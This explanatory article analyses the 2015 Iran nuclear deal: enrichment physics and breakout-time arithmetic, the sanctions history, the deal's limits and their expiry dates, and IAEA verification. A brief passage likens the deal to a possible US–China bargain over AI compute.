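# Iran's 2015 nuclear deal as verified one-sided limits traded for sanctions relief

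## Uranium enrichment, sanctions and the bargain of 2015

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), better known as the Iran nuclear deal, was an agreement that Iran reached with France, Germany, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and the United States in Vienna on 14 July 2015. The European Union coordinated the six countries' side of the talks, so the deal calls them the E3/EU+3. Americans mostly call them the P5+1, for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council plus Germany. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections to check that it kept them. In return, the six lifted sanctions, but they accepted no limits on their own nuclear programmes.

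### Why the same machines make reactor fuel and bomb material

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, versions of one element that differ slightly in mass. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is the lighter uranium-235, the only one of the two that can keep a chain reaction going. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with a share of 3% to 5%, while weapon designers want more than 90%.

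Chemistry cannot separate the two isotopes, because they behave identically in reactions. *Uranium Enrichment*, by the industry's World Nuclear Association, explains that gas centrifuges instead use the difference in mass, which is a little over 1%. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a tall rotor that spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, engineers link hundreds or thousands of them, each passing its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. The same centrifuges can produce bomb material if operators run reactor-grade gas through more stages.

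The effort has its own measure, the separative work unit (SWU). Engineers give each batch of uranium a value that depends only on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work is then the value of the product plus the value of the leftovers (the "tails") minus the value of the feed, each multiplied by its mass in kilograms. This amount doesn't depend on the type of centrifuge, but a better machine delivers more SWU in a year. Iran's oldest model delivers about 1, its newest 6 to 10, and a typical Western one around 50.

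Those last figures come from the physicist John Holdren's May 2026 explainer, *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, which also shows that enrichment is awkward to regulate because most of the work of making bomb material is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. Making a kilogram of 93% bomb material from natural uranium takes 202 SWU. That kilogram requires 19.7 kilograms of 5% reactor fuel, which takes 7.29 SWU per kilogram to make. Producing the reactor fuel therefore takes about 144 SWU, or 71% of the total.

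A rough count of atoms shows why most of the work of enrichment comes at the start. Of every 10,000 atoms of natural uranium, 70 are uranium-235. Assuming no losses, a plant must remove about 8,600 of the uranium-238 atoms to reach 5% uranium-235, but only about 1,300 more to reach 93%.

Breakout time is the time from deciding to break the limits to having enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The table uses Holdren's figures for a bomb containing 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93%, and assumes a plant that delivers 5,000 SWU a year.

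| Starting material | Feed needed | Separative work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,800 kg | 5,050 SWU | about a year |
| Reactor fuel (5%) | about 490 kg | 1,450 SWU | about 3½ months |
| Uranium at 60% | about 39 kg | about 130 SWU | about 10 days |

The three rows have the same plant but different stockpiles. Breakout time therefore depends on the stock of enriched uranium as much as on the number of centrifuges, so a deal that capped only one of them would achieve little.

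These numbers are less certain than they look. They leave out the time to re-pipe the plant and the time to turn the metal into a weapon. Holdren reports estimates of a month to a year for the second step. Analysts also disagree about how much enrichment work a bomb takes. *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) gives about 4,000 SWU, while Holdren's figures give about 5,000 for an efficient implosion design and 10,000 for a crude gun-type one. Estimates for the same plant can therefore differ by a factor of more than two.

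Power stations also need far more enrichment than bombs do. One large reactor uses about 146,000 SWU a year, enough, by Holdren's figures, for some 15 gun-type bombs or 30 implosion bombs. Just before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran had an estimated capacity of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little to fuel its only power reactor, at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel, but enough in theory for at least six bombs a year. Any capacity large enough to fuel a country's own power stations would therefore also put it close to a bomb.

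A second route to a bomb uses plutonium, which forms inside reactors and can be extracted from the spent fuel at a reprocessing plant. Iran had no such plant, but it was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak that would have been suited to producing plutonium, so every negotiation covered Arak as well as the centrifuges.

### A treaty that had already sorted the world's states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments began signing in July 1968, divides its members into two classes. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the UN-linked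 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material.

The members without weapons got two things in return. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as a country keeps its promise about weapons. Article IV does not mention enrichment, and Iran and the United States have long disagreed over whether the right includes it.

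Iran's parliament ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1970. When negotiations over its centrifuges began, Iran had therefore been legally barred from acquiring nuclear weapons for more than thirty years. Five of the six governments negotiating with Iran were the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises. An Iranian demand that the United States cap its own enrichment in exchange would have had no basis in the law that both sides cited.

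That explains why the six offered no limits of their own, but not why Iran had to accept special ones. Germany, Japan and Brazil are also barred from weapons, and all three have enrichment plants. Iran was treated differently because it had a record of hiding things from the inspectors. In a November 2013 statement reproduced in The Iran Primer's *Geneva Deal II*, President Obama argued that Iran should have access to peaceful nuclear energy like any nation, but had to accept strict limits because it had violated its obligations. Iran and some of its neighbours saw a double standard. At the Security Council in 2010, Lebanon's ambassador complained of selective enforcement, pointing out that Israel was the only country in the region with nuclear weapons. The complaint had moral force, but very little legal force because Israel has never joined the treaty.

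### From the disclosures of 2002 to the oil embargo of 2012

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran had secret nuclear sites near Natanz and Arak. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* (2023) traces what followed. France, Germany and the United Kingdom got Iran to promise to suspend enrichment work in 2003 and again in 2004. Iran ended the second suspension in August 2005 by restarting the plant that makes the feed gas for enrichment. That September the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement, and in February 2006 it referred the case to the Security Council. Two months later Iran announced that it had enriched uranium for the first time, to about 3.5%.

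The Council made suspension a legal obligation in July 2006. When Iran refused, the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions, in December 2006, March 2007, March 2008 and June 2010. The early rounds were narrow, banning nuclear and missile technology and freezing the assets of named people and firms. Opinion hardened after the American, British and French leaders revealed a hidden second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom in September 2009, and Iran began enriching to 20% in February 2010. France's ambassador told the Council that Fordow was far too small for any civilian purpose, and its planned capacity supports his claim. Iran designed the plant for about 2,800 centrifuges, which, if they were the oldest model, would provide less than 2% of the enrichment one power reactor needs.

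The fourth round, resolution 1929, added an arms embargo and restrictions on banks and shipping. China and Russia voted for it. Brazil and Turkey voted against it because they had just persuaded Iran to send 1,200 kilograms of enriched uranium abroad in exchange for research-reactor fuel, and they thought sanctions would ruin the chance for diplomacy. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010), the Council also offered to suspend the measures for as long as Iran suspended all enrichment, so it was still demanding a complete halt.

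The sanctions that seriously hurt Iran's economy came from the United States and the EU. American law had long kept American companies out of Iran. At the end of 2011 Congress also authorised penalties on foreign banks that handled transactions with Iran's central bank. Such secondary sanctions, which punish firms outside the United States for dealing with a third country, work because few banks will risk losing their American business. An Asian importer that wanted Iranian crude might find no bank willing to transfer the payment. In January 2012 the EU decided to ban imports of Iranian oil from that July and to stop European companies insuring the tankers, which hampered deliveries to buyers outside the EU as well.

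Iran's crude exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012 and 1.1 million in the first nine months of 2013, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The economy shrank by about 5% in 2013, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2015) says the pressure "arguably contributed" to Iran's acceptance of limits.

Sanctions probably brought Iran to the table with something to gain, but it is much harder to show that they would have produced an agreement if the six powers had kept demanding zero enrichment, as they did in 2010. The programme grew throughout the years of sanctions, from a first pilot batch in 2006 to more than 16,000 installed centrifuges at Natanz alone before the deal took effect. In June 2013 Iranian voters elected Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator who promised more openness, though American and Iranian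 officials were already meeting secretly in Oman by that March, under his hard-line predecessor. The other side also changed its position. In 2009 the Obama administration dropped the American refusal to join talks until Iran had met the UN's demands, and by late 2013 the six powers had stopped insisting on zero enrichment.

### The interim deal of November 2013

At talks in Istanbul in January 2011, Iran asked the six powers to recognise its right to enrich and to end sanctions before it would discuss anything else, and they refused. The Joint Plan of Action, which the parties agreed in Geneva on 24 November 2013, avoided this impasse by leaving the large questions open and exchanging small, reversible steps that lasted six months at a time.

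Iran's commitments in the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* mostly froze its nuclear program. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5%, dilute half of its 20% uranium and turn the other half into an oxide for reactor fuel. It would install no additional centrifuges, open no new enrichment sites and halt the main work at Arak. Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily and gained access to the workshops where Iran made centrifuges.

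In return, the six powers promised not to impose new nuclear-related sanctions, though the US promise bound only the administration, and Congress could still pass its own. They suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and the car industry, licensed spare parts for airliners, and released some of Iran's oil money held abroad. The package was worth about $7 billion, or perhaps six weeks of lost oil exports, based on an earlier estimate, quoted in a Senate Energy Committee document, that those losses were costing Iran up to $5 billion a month. Oil sales stayed at their reduced level, and the main banking sanctions stayed in force.

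Each side had kept its main asset, Iran its centrifuges and the six powers their oil and banking sanctions, and either could return to its earlier position if the talks failed. The parties extended the arrangement twice while they negotiated, and the IAEA reported that Iran was complying. The text also outlined a final agreement under which Iran's enrichment programme would have agreed limits for an agreed number of years, after which Iran would be treated like any other non-nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

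### The bargain and its fate

Under the final deal of July 2015, Iran cut the number of its working centrifuges, shipped out most of its enriched uranium, agreed to enrich no further than 3.67%, disabled the core of the Arak reactor and opened its programme to closer inspection. Most of the limits were due to expire after 10 to 15 years. No other party accepted limits on its own nuclear programme. On 16 January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps, the UN and the EU lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions and the United States suspended its secondary ones. Americans remained largely barred from trading with Iran.

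The exchange held in full for a little over two years. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, which effectively ended the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

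### The same pattern applied to AI chips

Some of the same ingredients exist in artificial intelligence. Developers train and run AI systems using computing power, or compute, which they measure in chips or arithmetic operations. AI chips perform enormous numbers of these operations in parallel, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. US export controls require companies to get a government licence to sell China the most capable of these chips or the equipment for making them.

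Under a bargain modeled on Iran's, China would cap its compute and let outsiders verify the cap. In return, the United States would let China buy chips that export controls otherwise deny it, without capping anything of its own. Chips would be the equivalent of centrifuges, since both serve harmless and dangerous purposes equally well, and access to chips would replace access to oil buyers and banks as the reward. AI has no counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran had renounced nuclear weapons decades before anyone asked it to limit its centrifuges, whereas China has signed nothing that gives it a lower status than the United States on AI.

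## Who was limited, in what, and for how long

The 2015 deal sets duties for both Iran and the other parties, but only Iran's duties restrict nuclear equipment. The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015) reproduces the full text. Paragraphs 1 to 17 cover what Iran had to do to its nuclear programme and how inspectors would monitor it. Paragraphs 18 to 33 cover what the other parties had to do for Iran, and the last four paragraphs cover timing and disputes.

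### What each side owed

The other parties' duties were mostly to lift UN, EU and American secondary sanctions. The United States also agreed to allow sales of airliners to Iran and imports of Iranian carpets and food.

The rest is technical help. The six powers offered joint projects on power stations, research reactors, fusion and nuclear medicine, mostly in loose terms such as "are prepared to cooperate" or "as appropriate". They made a firmer promise about fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, which runs on uranium enriched to almost 20%. If Iran could find no commercial supplier, the six would provide the uranium in lots of about 5 kilograms, sending each lot only after inspectors had confirmed that Iran had turned the previous one into fuel or medical targets. This removed Iran's civilian reason for enriching to 20% and limited how much of the material it held at any time.

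Neither list limits the centrifuges, reactors or warheads of any country but Iran. The same is true of EEAS's *Annex I*, the official text of the nuclear measures from the EU's diplomatic service. In its 82 numbered paragraphs, the six powers appear mainly as helpers who redesign a reactor, test fuel or arrange a buyer for surplus uranium. The nearest thing to a restriction on other countries is a procurement channel, through which they had to seek approval before selling Iran sensitive nuclear goods, but it did not limit what they could build at home.

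Iran owed limits on its nuclear program, while the other parties owed money, trade and technical help. The parties described the deal in its preamble as containing "reciprocal commitments", which is accurate if it means only that both sides owed something. Either side could also take a complaint to the Joint Commission, a body of the deal's eight participants, and stop performing its commitments if the complaint wasn't resolved to its satisfaction. On disarmament, the five nuclear-armed parties only acknowledged that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the "essential foundation" for pursuing it.

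Under clause iv of the preamble, successful implementation would lead to Iran's programme being treated like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state. Under clause xi, none of the measures set a precedent for any other state. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal*, which is critical of the agreement, calls the combination a "striking inconsistency". The two clauses are easier to reconcile if the limits are seen as a temporary probation specific to Iran. Even after the probation, Iran would be equal only to other non-nuclear-weapon states, such as Germany and Japan, and not to nuclear-armed states such as the United States.

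### The limits and what each one blocked

The periods in the table run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, and the paragraph numbers refer to Annex I. The IR-1 is Iran's oldest centrifuge model.

| Limit on Iran | Paragraphs | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 27 | 10 years |
| Research with uranium on four newer models only, keeping none of the product | 32–39 | 10 years, looser from year 8½ |
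| New centrifuges only as spares or for permitted research | 61–63 | looser after year 8, and again after year 10 |
| No enrichment method other than gas centrifuges | 81 | 10 years |
| Enrichment no higher than 3.67% | 28 | 15 years |
| No more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent | 56 | 15 years |
| Enrichment at Natanz only, with no nuclear material at Fordow | 45, 72 | 15 years |
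| No reprocessing of spent fuel, separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or work on uranium or plutonium metal | 18–20, 24–25 | 15 years, with small exceptions |
| Arak reactor rebuilt to a new design, its spent fuel sent abroad | 2–3, 11 | life of the reactor for the spent fuel |
| No work on listed weapon technologies | 82 | no end date |

Before the deal, Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges installed and was enriching uranium with about 9,900 of them, according to *3. Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center. The limits halved the number of working machines and removed about two-thirds of the installed ones. Iran stored the surplus in a hall of the Natanz plant under IAEA monitoring and could take out IR-1 centrifuges only to replace broken ones, one for one.

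The cap specified the IR-1 because 5,060 better centrifuges would have had much more enrichment capacity. Iran's second-generation models, the IR-2m and IR-4, delivered about 3.7 and 3.8 SWU a year in production, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016). That is roughly four times the output of an IR-1. Iran might also have improved the IR-1, so paragraph 55 required it to agree with the IAEA on how to measure each model's output.

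The limits on enrichment level and stockpile size depended on each other. Uranium hexafluoride is about one-third fluorine by weight, so 300 kilograms of the gas holds about 203 kilograms of uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, that contains 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, far less than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. At 20%, it would contain about 41 kilograms, and the 5,060 permitted centrifuges could in theory enrich the gas to bomb material in under three weeks.

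Iran's centrifuges kept producing enriched uranium, so to stay within the stock limit it had to keep diluting the excess or selling it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges would make 1,400 to 2,000 kilograms of enriched hexafluoride a year, enough to reach the limit in about two or three months. Iran also promised not to build a plant for turning fuel plates or scrap back into gas, which would have given it a way around the limit.

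Fordow mattered because of its location. Chin and Lincy describe it as fortified to withstand most airstrikes, so it would have been the safest place for Iran to rush to build a bomb. Iran kept 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges there, but 348 of them were to make non-radioactive isotopes in a joint project with Russia and the other 696 were to stand idle.

At Arak, Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled it with concrete. The original reactor could have made one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year, according to Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. The new design had at most half the power and used slightly enriched fuel. According to figures attached to the annex, a full load of fuel would contain about 850 grams of plutonium-239 after about 250 days, or about 78% of the plutonium in the fuel. Weapon-grade plutonium is usually at least 93% plutonium-239, and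 a bomb needs several kilograms. Iran also had to send the spent fuel abroad and could not reprocess it, so the failure of one safeguard alone would not have given it usable plutonium.

The research limits were meant to delay better centrifuges without stopping work on them. Iran could run a cascade of up to ten IR-4s, a single IR-5 and small groups of IR-6s and IR-8s, its most advanced designs. In the IR-6 and IR-8 test lines, welded pipes mixed the enriched gas back into the depleted gas, so engineers could learn how the machines behaved without keeping any enriched uranium. Iran could simulate new models on a computer but needed the Joint Commission's approval before testing a prototype.

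### How the limits added up to a year

The United States wanted a breakout time of at least a year. Its officials thought this would give them time to detect a violation and respond with diplomacy or force, according to the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, by the former IAEA safeguards chief Olli Heinonen and Simon Henderson.

The formula for separative work shows roughly how the limits produce that year. The IAEA's 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Suppose Iran starts from natural uranium, at 0.711%, and leaves 0.3% in the tails. The amount of uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out, which fixes the masses of feed (F) and tails (W) for a given mass of product (P):

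F = P × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 6,062 kg

W = F − P ≈ 6,035 kg

The value function V then gives the work:

SWU = P × V(0.90) + W × V(0.003) − F × V(0.00711)

= 27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 ≈ 5,360

The feed comes to 218 kilograms for each kilogram of product, close to the 211 in a worked example in *SWU for You and Me* (2009). The total is also in line with a Washington Institute fact sheet's figure of about 5,000 SWU for a bomb.

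The output of an IR-1 is less certain. American officials assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year and Iran used 0.66, according to the Washington Institute, which took the figures from analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* puts the average at 0.79, based on production data from Natanz. At 0.9 SWU each, the 5,060 machines deliver 4,554 SWU a year and need about 14 months to make a bomb's worth of uranium.

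But Iran would also have its permitted stock of 300 kilograms of enriched gas, which contains 203 kilograms of uranium. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, who call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". By the same formula, making the uranium in that stock takes about 945 SWU. If Iran used the stock first, it would have about 4,415 SWU left to do, which would take 11.6 months.

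Before the deal, the usual estimate of Iran's breakout time was two to three months. Iran then held more than 7 tonnes of low-enriched hexafluoride, so it could have started from that instead of natural uranium. With that much material, it could have left as much uranium-235 in the tails as natural uranium contains, and would then have needed only about 1,460 SWU. The table applies the same arithmetic, at 0.9 SWU a machine, to each combination of limits.

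| Machines | Ample stock at 3.67% | Stock capped at 300 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 IR-1s, as before the deal | about 2 months | about 6 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | just under 4 months | just under 12 months |

Cutting the number of centrifuges roughly doubles the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and capping its enriched uranium stockpile triples it. To reach a year by cutting centrifuges alone, the negotiators would have had to leave Iran only about 1,600 of them, a limit that would have been much harder to win support for in Tehran.

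These figures assume ideal conditions, and the uncertainty is several months in each direction. The head of Iran's atomic agency claimed outputs for the IR-1 that Heinonen and Henderson converted to 1.3 SWU a year. That rate would cut the one-year estimate to seven or eight months. The Institute for Science and International Security also got seven months, assuming Iran would reinstall its stored IR-2ms. Iran's own figure of 0.66 SWU gives 16 months in the calculation above. Iran had also arranged its cascades to make reactor fuel and had never produced bomb-grade uranium, so it could expect technical problems. The Wisconsin Project also reached one year, but it assumed a smaller bomb that takes 4,000 SWU, less productive machines and no use of the stock.

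A bigger reservation is that breakout time covers only known plants. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that American intelligence agencies thought Iran would be more likely to build a bomb at secret sites. The one-year breakout time was therefore useful mainly alongside inspections that could find such sites.

### How the limits were due to end

The first change was due at the end of year 8, in January 2024, when Iran could start making up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, but without rotors, the spinning tubes that do the separating. Six months later it could test up to 30 of each together. The cap of 5,060 would expire in January 2026, along with the ban on other enrichment methods, and Iran could begin producing complete IR-6s and IR-8s.

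The public text has little on what would follow. The details were in a plan that Iran submitted to the IAEA and the parties kept confidential. The Associated Press obtained the plan in July 2016, and the Institute for Science and International Security then published its terms from a copy it had seen. Between years 11 and 13, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s. It would also start testing full-scale cascades of IR-6s and IR-8s.

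The institute put the resulting capacity at 14,567 SWU a year, about three times the level of the first decade, and breakout time at four months by the end of year 13, in January 2029. The calculation above gives 3.6 months for the same plant, assuming Iran still kept to the 300-kilogram limit. The plan commits Iran to "expand installed enrichment capacity" throughout the period, which contradicts the Arms Control Association's claim that the limits for these years would keep overall capacity the same.

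In January 2031 the 15-year limits would also expire, so Iran could enrich uranium to any level, stockpile any amount and resume enrichment at Fordow. Inspectors would keep tracking centrifuge rotors until 2036 and uranium ore until 2041.

The Security Council counted its timetable separately, from 18 October 2015, when the deal formally took effect. It was to end its consideration of Iran's nuclear program ten years later, about three months before the centrifuge cap expired.

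### The dispute over the sunsets

Critics saw these expiry dates, or sunsets, as the deal's central flaw, because Iran would still have its nuclear programme when the limits ended. In October 2015, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei called on the government to plan for an enrichment capacity of 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years, which Chin and Lincy calculate could make fuel for almost 50 bombs annually. Iran could have given a credible civilian reason for this capacity, since by Holdren's figures it could supply little more than one large power reactor. Some contributors to *3. Uranium* expected breakout time to return to two or three months by year 15, while others expected it to fall to a few weeks if Iran perfected its advanced machines.

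The limits would end on schedule even if inspectors still had doubts, because the deal had no provision for extending them. A favourable finding by the IAEA could, however, bring forward some of the remaining sanctions relief. After fifteen years of compliance, the same limits would end whether Iran's leaders had given up on a bomb or were waiting to build one.

Critics also thought Iran would be in a stronger position when the limits expired than it had been in 2015. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that making advanced centrifuges from year 8 would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits lapsed. Iran also kept its old centrifuges, stored only feet from where it would reinstall them.

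The confidential plan also had gaps. It allowed 2,500 centrifuges of any output above 5 SWU, so Iran could raise its total enrichment capacity by making each one enrich faster. It limited centrifuge production to numbers "consistent" with the plan without defining the word, and Iran called the plan voluntary. The Institute for Science and International Security could not see what the other parties could do under the deal if Iran chose to speed up. It also feared that a large declared industry would support secret enrichment and make it harder to detect.

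Defenders answered that several commitments would outlast the 15 years. Paragraph 82's ban on weapon work has no end date. It covers computer models of nuclear explosives, specialised detonation systems and neutron sources, though the Joint Commission could approve some equipment for other uses. Tracking centrifuge rotors until 2036 would make it harder to equip a secret plant, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still forbid Iran to acquire a bomb.

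This answers only part of the objection. Permanent bans and longer monitoring improve the chances of catching a weapons programme, but they don't slow one down. Some of the later commitments were also weak. For the period after year 15, Iran said only that it "does not intend" to reprocess spent fuel, and its ratification of the IAEA's stronger inspection rules depended on its parliament.

The better defence of the deal was to compare it with having no deal. According to *3. Uranium*, Iran could have kept adding centrifuges and enriched uranium without limits until breakout took weeks or days. The Brookings commentator, who had worked on the American fact sheet for the 2013 interim deal, thought it laughable to prefer about 20,000 installed centrifuges and 10 tonnes of enriched uranium to less than a third as many centrifuges and 3% as much uranium.

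He also defended storing the spare centrifuges instead of destroying them. Iran had never installed more than about 6,000 in a year, he argued, so inspectors would almost certainly have noticed an attempt to reinstall 13,000. If the spares had been destroyed, Iran would have demanded a factory to make replacements, and legitimate production on that scale could have hidden parts going to a secret site.

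This defence works well against people who wanted no agreement, but less well against those who wanted the same agreement for longer. They could accept every figure in the defence and still think the six powers should have insisted on 25 years. Breakout calculations cannot show whether Iran would have agreed to that, or what it would have demanded in return.

The argument remains unsettled because the deal broke down before its main expiry dates. Even the return of UN sanctions, which ended the deal, came four months before the cap on centrifuges was due to expire. Nobody can know whether Iran, after a decade of full sanctions relief, would have followed its plan or moved quickly towards Khamenei's target.

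After 2019, Iran showed how fast it could rebuild. Its breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months by late February 2020, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) estimates that Iran's operating enrichment capacity had reached about 16,600 SWU a year by September 2022, more than Iran had planned for January 2029.

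Defenders of the deal can fairly say that Iran expanded much faster without the limits than it had planned to under them. Critics can reply that the deal let Iran keep the means to do so. According to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges*, Iran scaled up with IR-2ms and IR-4s, two models it had kept developing under the deal. These years are not a clean test of either argument, because Iran was retaliating against renewed American sanctions and might have behaved differently if there had never been a deal.

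The monitoring was supposed to outlast the limits, but it fared no better. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran made just 10% more advanced centrifuges from February 2021 to May 2025 than it installed at known plants, it would have more than 1,300 left over that it might be hiding. This is a hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the extra centrifuges exist. But a secret plant for about 1,500 centrifuges would need only as much floor space as a hockey rink.

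## Checking that Iran kept the limits

IAEA inspectors were responsible for detecting violations of the limits. Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, lets them account for the nuclear material that Iran declares. The Additional Protocol, which supplements that agreement, obliges a country to declare more of its nuclear work and lets inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material. Iran had applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, and IAEA records show that it applied the protocol again from Implementation Day until 23 February 2021. Iran also agreed to tell inspectors about any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. The deal added measures that went further than these.

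### Following the uranium and the machines

A hidden enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so the inspectors watched both supplies from their origin. Annex I, in the EEAS text, gives these terms from Implementation Day:

| Stage | What inspectors could do | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate | Verify output and imports, and check that all of it reached a conversion plant | 25 |
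| Centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | Number and count them, and watch the machines that make them | 20 |
| Natanz and Fordow | Enter daily on request | 15 |
| Stored centrifuges and pipework | Monitor continuously | 15 |
| Electronic seals and enrichment monitors | Collect readings automatically | 15 or longer |

Uranium mills produce a powder called ore concentrate, which a plant at Esfahan turns into the hexafluoride gas used in centrifuges. Inspectors knew how much powder Iran had made or imported, so taking some for a secret plant would have left a shortfall in the accounts.

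Between inspectors' visits to Natanz, monitors on the pipes measured the enrichment of the gas, so inspectors did not have to wait for laboratory results to learn that Iran had gone above 3.67%. Electronic seals showed whether anyone had opened them. The instruments sent their readings to an IAEA office at the site.

Iran had to list all its centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows (the flexible joints between sections of a tube) and declare the machines that shape both. Inspectors also tested the carbon fibre that went into new tubes. Before Iran took a spare centrifuge out of storage, inspectors confirmed that the machine it would replace had failed.

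The procurement channel covered what Iran bought abroad, including equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, a working group of the Joint Commission examined each proposed sale and the Council made the final decision. A purchase outside this channel was a violation, and nobody had to prove what Iran meant to do with the goods.

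By mid-2018 the Council had approved 24 proposals and rejected 3, exporting states had withdrawn 7, and 3 were still under review, according to the *U.N. Report on Security Council Resolution 2231*. That is very little trade for an industrial country, but the count doesn't show whether Iran bought little or bought outside the channel. In April 2018, the United Arab Emirates sent the UN documents about goods that may have bypassed the channel.

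Monitoring the whole chain made a secret enrichment plant harder to supply. Iran would also have had to hide a rotor workshop, a conversion line and a source of ore for the natural uranium, about 6 tonnes for one bomb on the earlier calculation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that foreign intelligence agencies had an independent 30% chance of finding each of these four sites. Iran's chance of hiding all four would be 0.7⁴, or 24%, compared with 70% for the enrichment plant alone. Real chances would not be independent, since a government that hides one site well will probably hide the others well too, but each extra site would still mean more people, purchases and buildings to hide.

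The method's weak point is the first inventory of rotors, which Iran itself supplied. Inspectors could verify only the parts Iran showed them, so they would never have counted any it had put aside before 2016.

### The 24 days

Paragraphs 74 to 78 of Annex I deal with places that Iran had not declared. If inspectors suspected hidden material or forbidden work at such a place, they had to follow these steps:

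1. They told Iran the basis for their concern and asked for an explanation. This step had no deadline.
2. If the explanation didn't satisfy them, they could request access in writing, giving reasons and relevant information. The clock started with this request.
3. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on a visit or on some other way to settle the matter.
4. If they failed, the members of the Joint Commission had up to 7 days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by at least five votes out of eight.
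5. Iran then had 3 days to do it.

The eight members were Iran, China, Russia and five Western members: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU. Each had one vote and none had a veto. The threshold was five votes, so the Western members, if united, could outvote Iran, Russia and China. In the Security Council, either Russia or China could have blocked them. After the United States withdrew in May 2018, the four remaining Western members would have needed China's or Russia's vote to reach five.

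Critics thought that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a site. How much that matters depends on what Iran was hiding. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), long-standing critics of Iran's cooperation with inspectors, describe some evidence from later inspections in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. Iran ran a small secret uranium conversion plant at Varamin, near Tehran, and cleaned it out in 2003 and 2004. When inspectors took samples there in 2020, about 16 years later, they still found man-made uranium particles. A few weeks would hardly have been enough to remove every trace of an enrichment plant, let alone the building.

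A more drastic clean-up can remove the evidence. In late 2003 and early 2004, Iran razed Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of its weapons programme, and carted away the rubble. Inspectors who arrived in June 2004 could take no useful samples, but Iran had had months to clear the site by then, and satellite images had shown the demolition.

The delay was a much bigger problem for weapons work that uses no uranium, because Iran could remove a computer in an afternoon and an explosives test may leave only ordinary chemicals. The 24-day rule was therefore fairly strong against a secret enrichment plant but weak against some of the design work that paragraph 82 banned.

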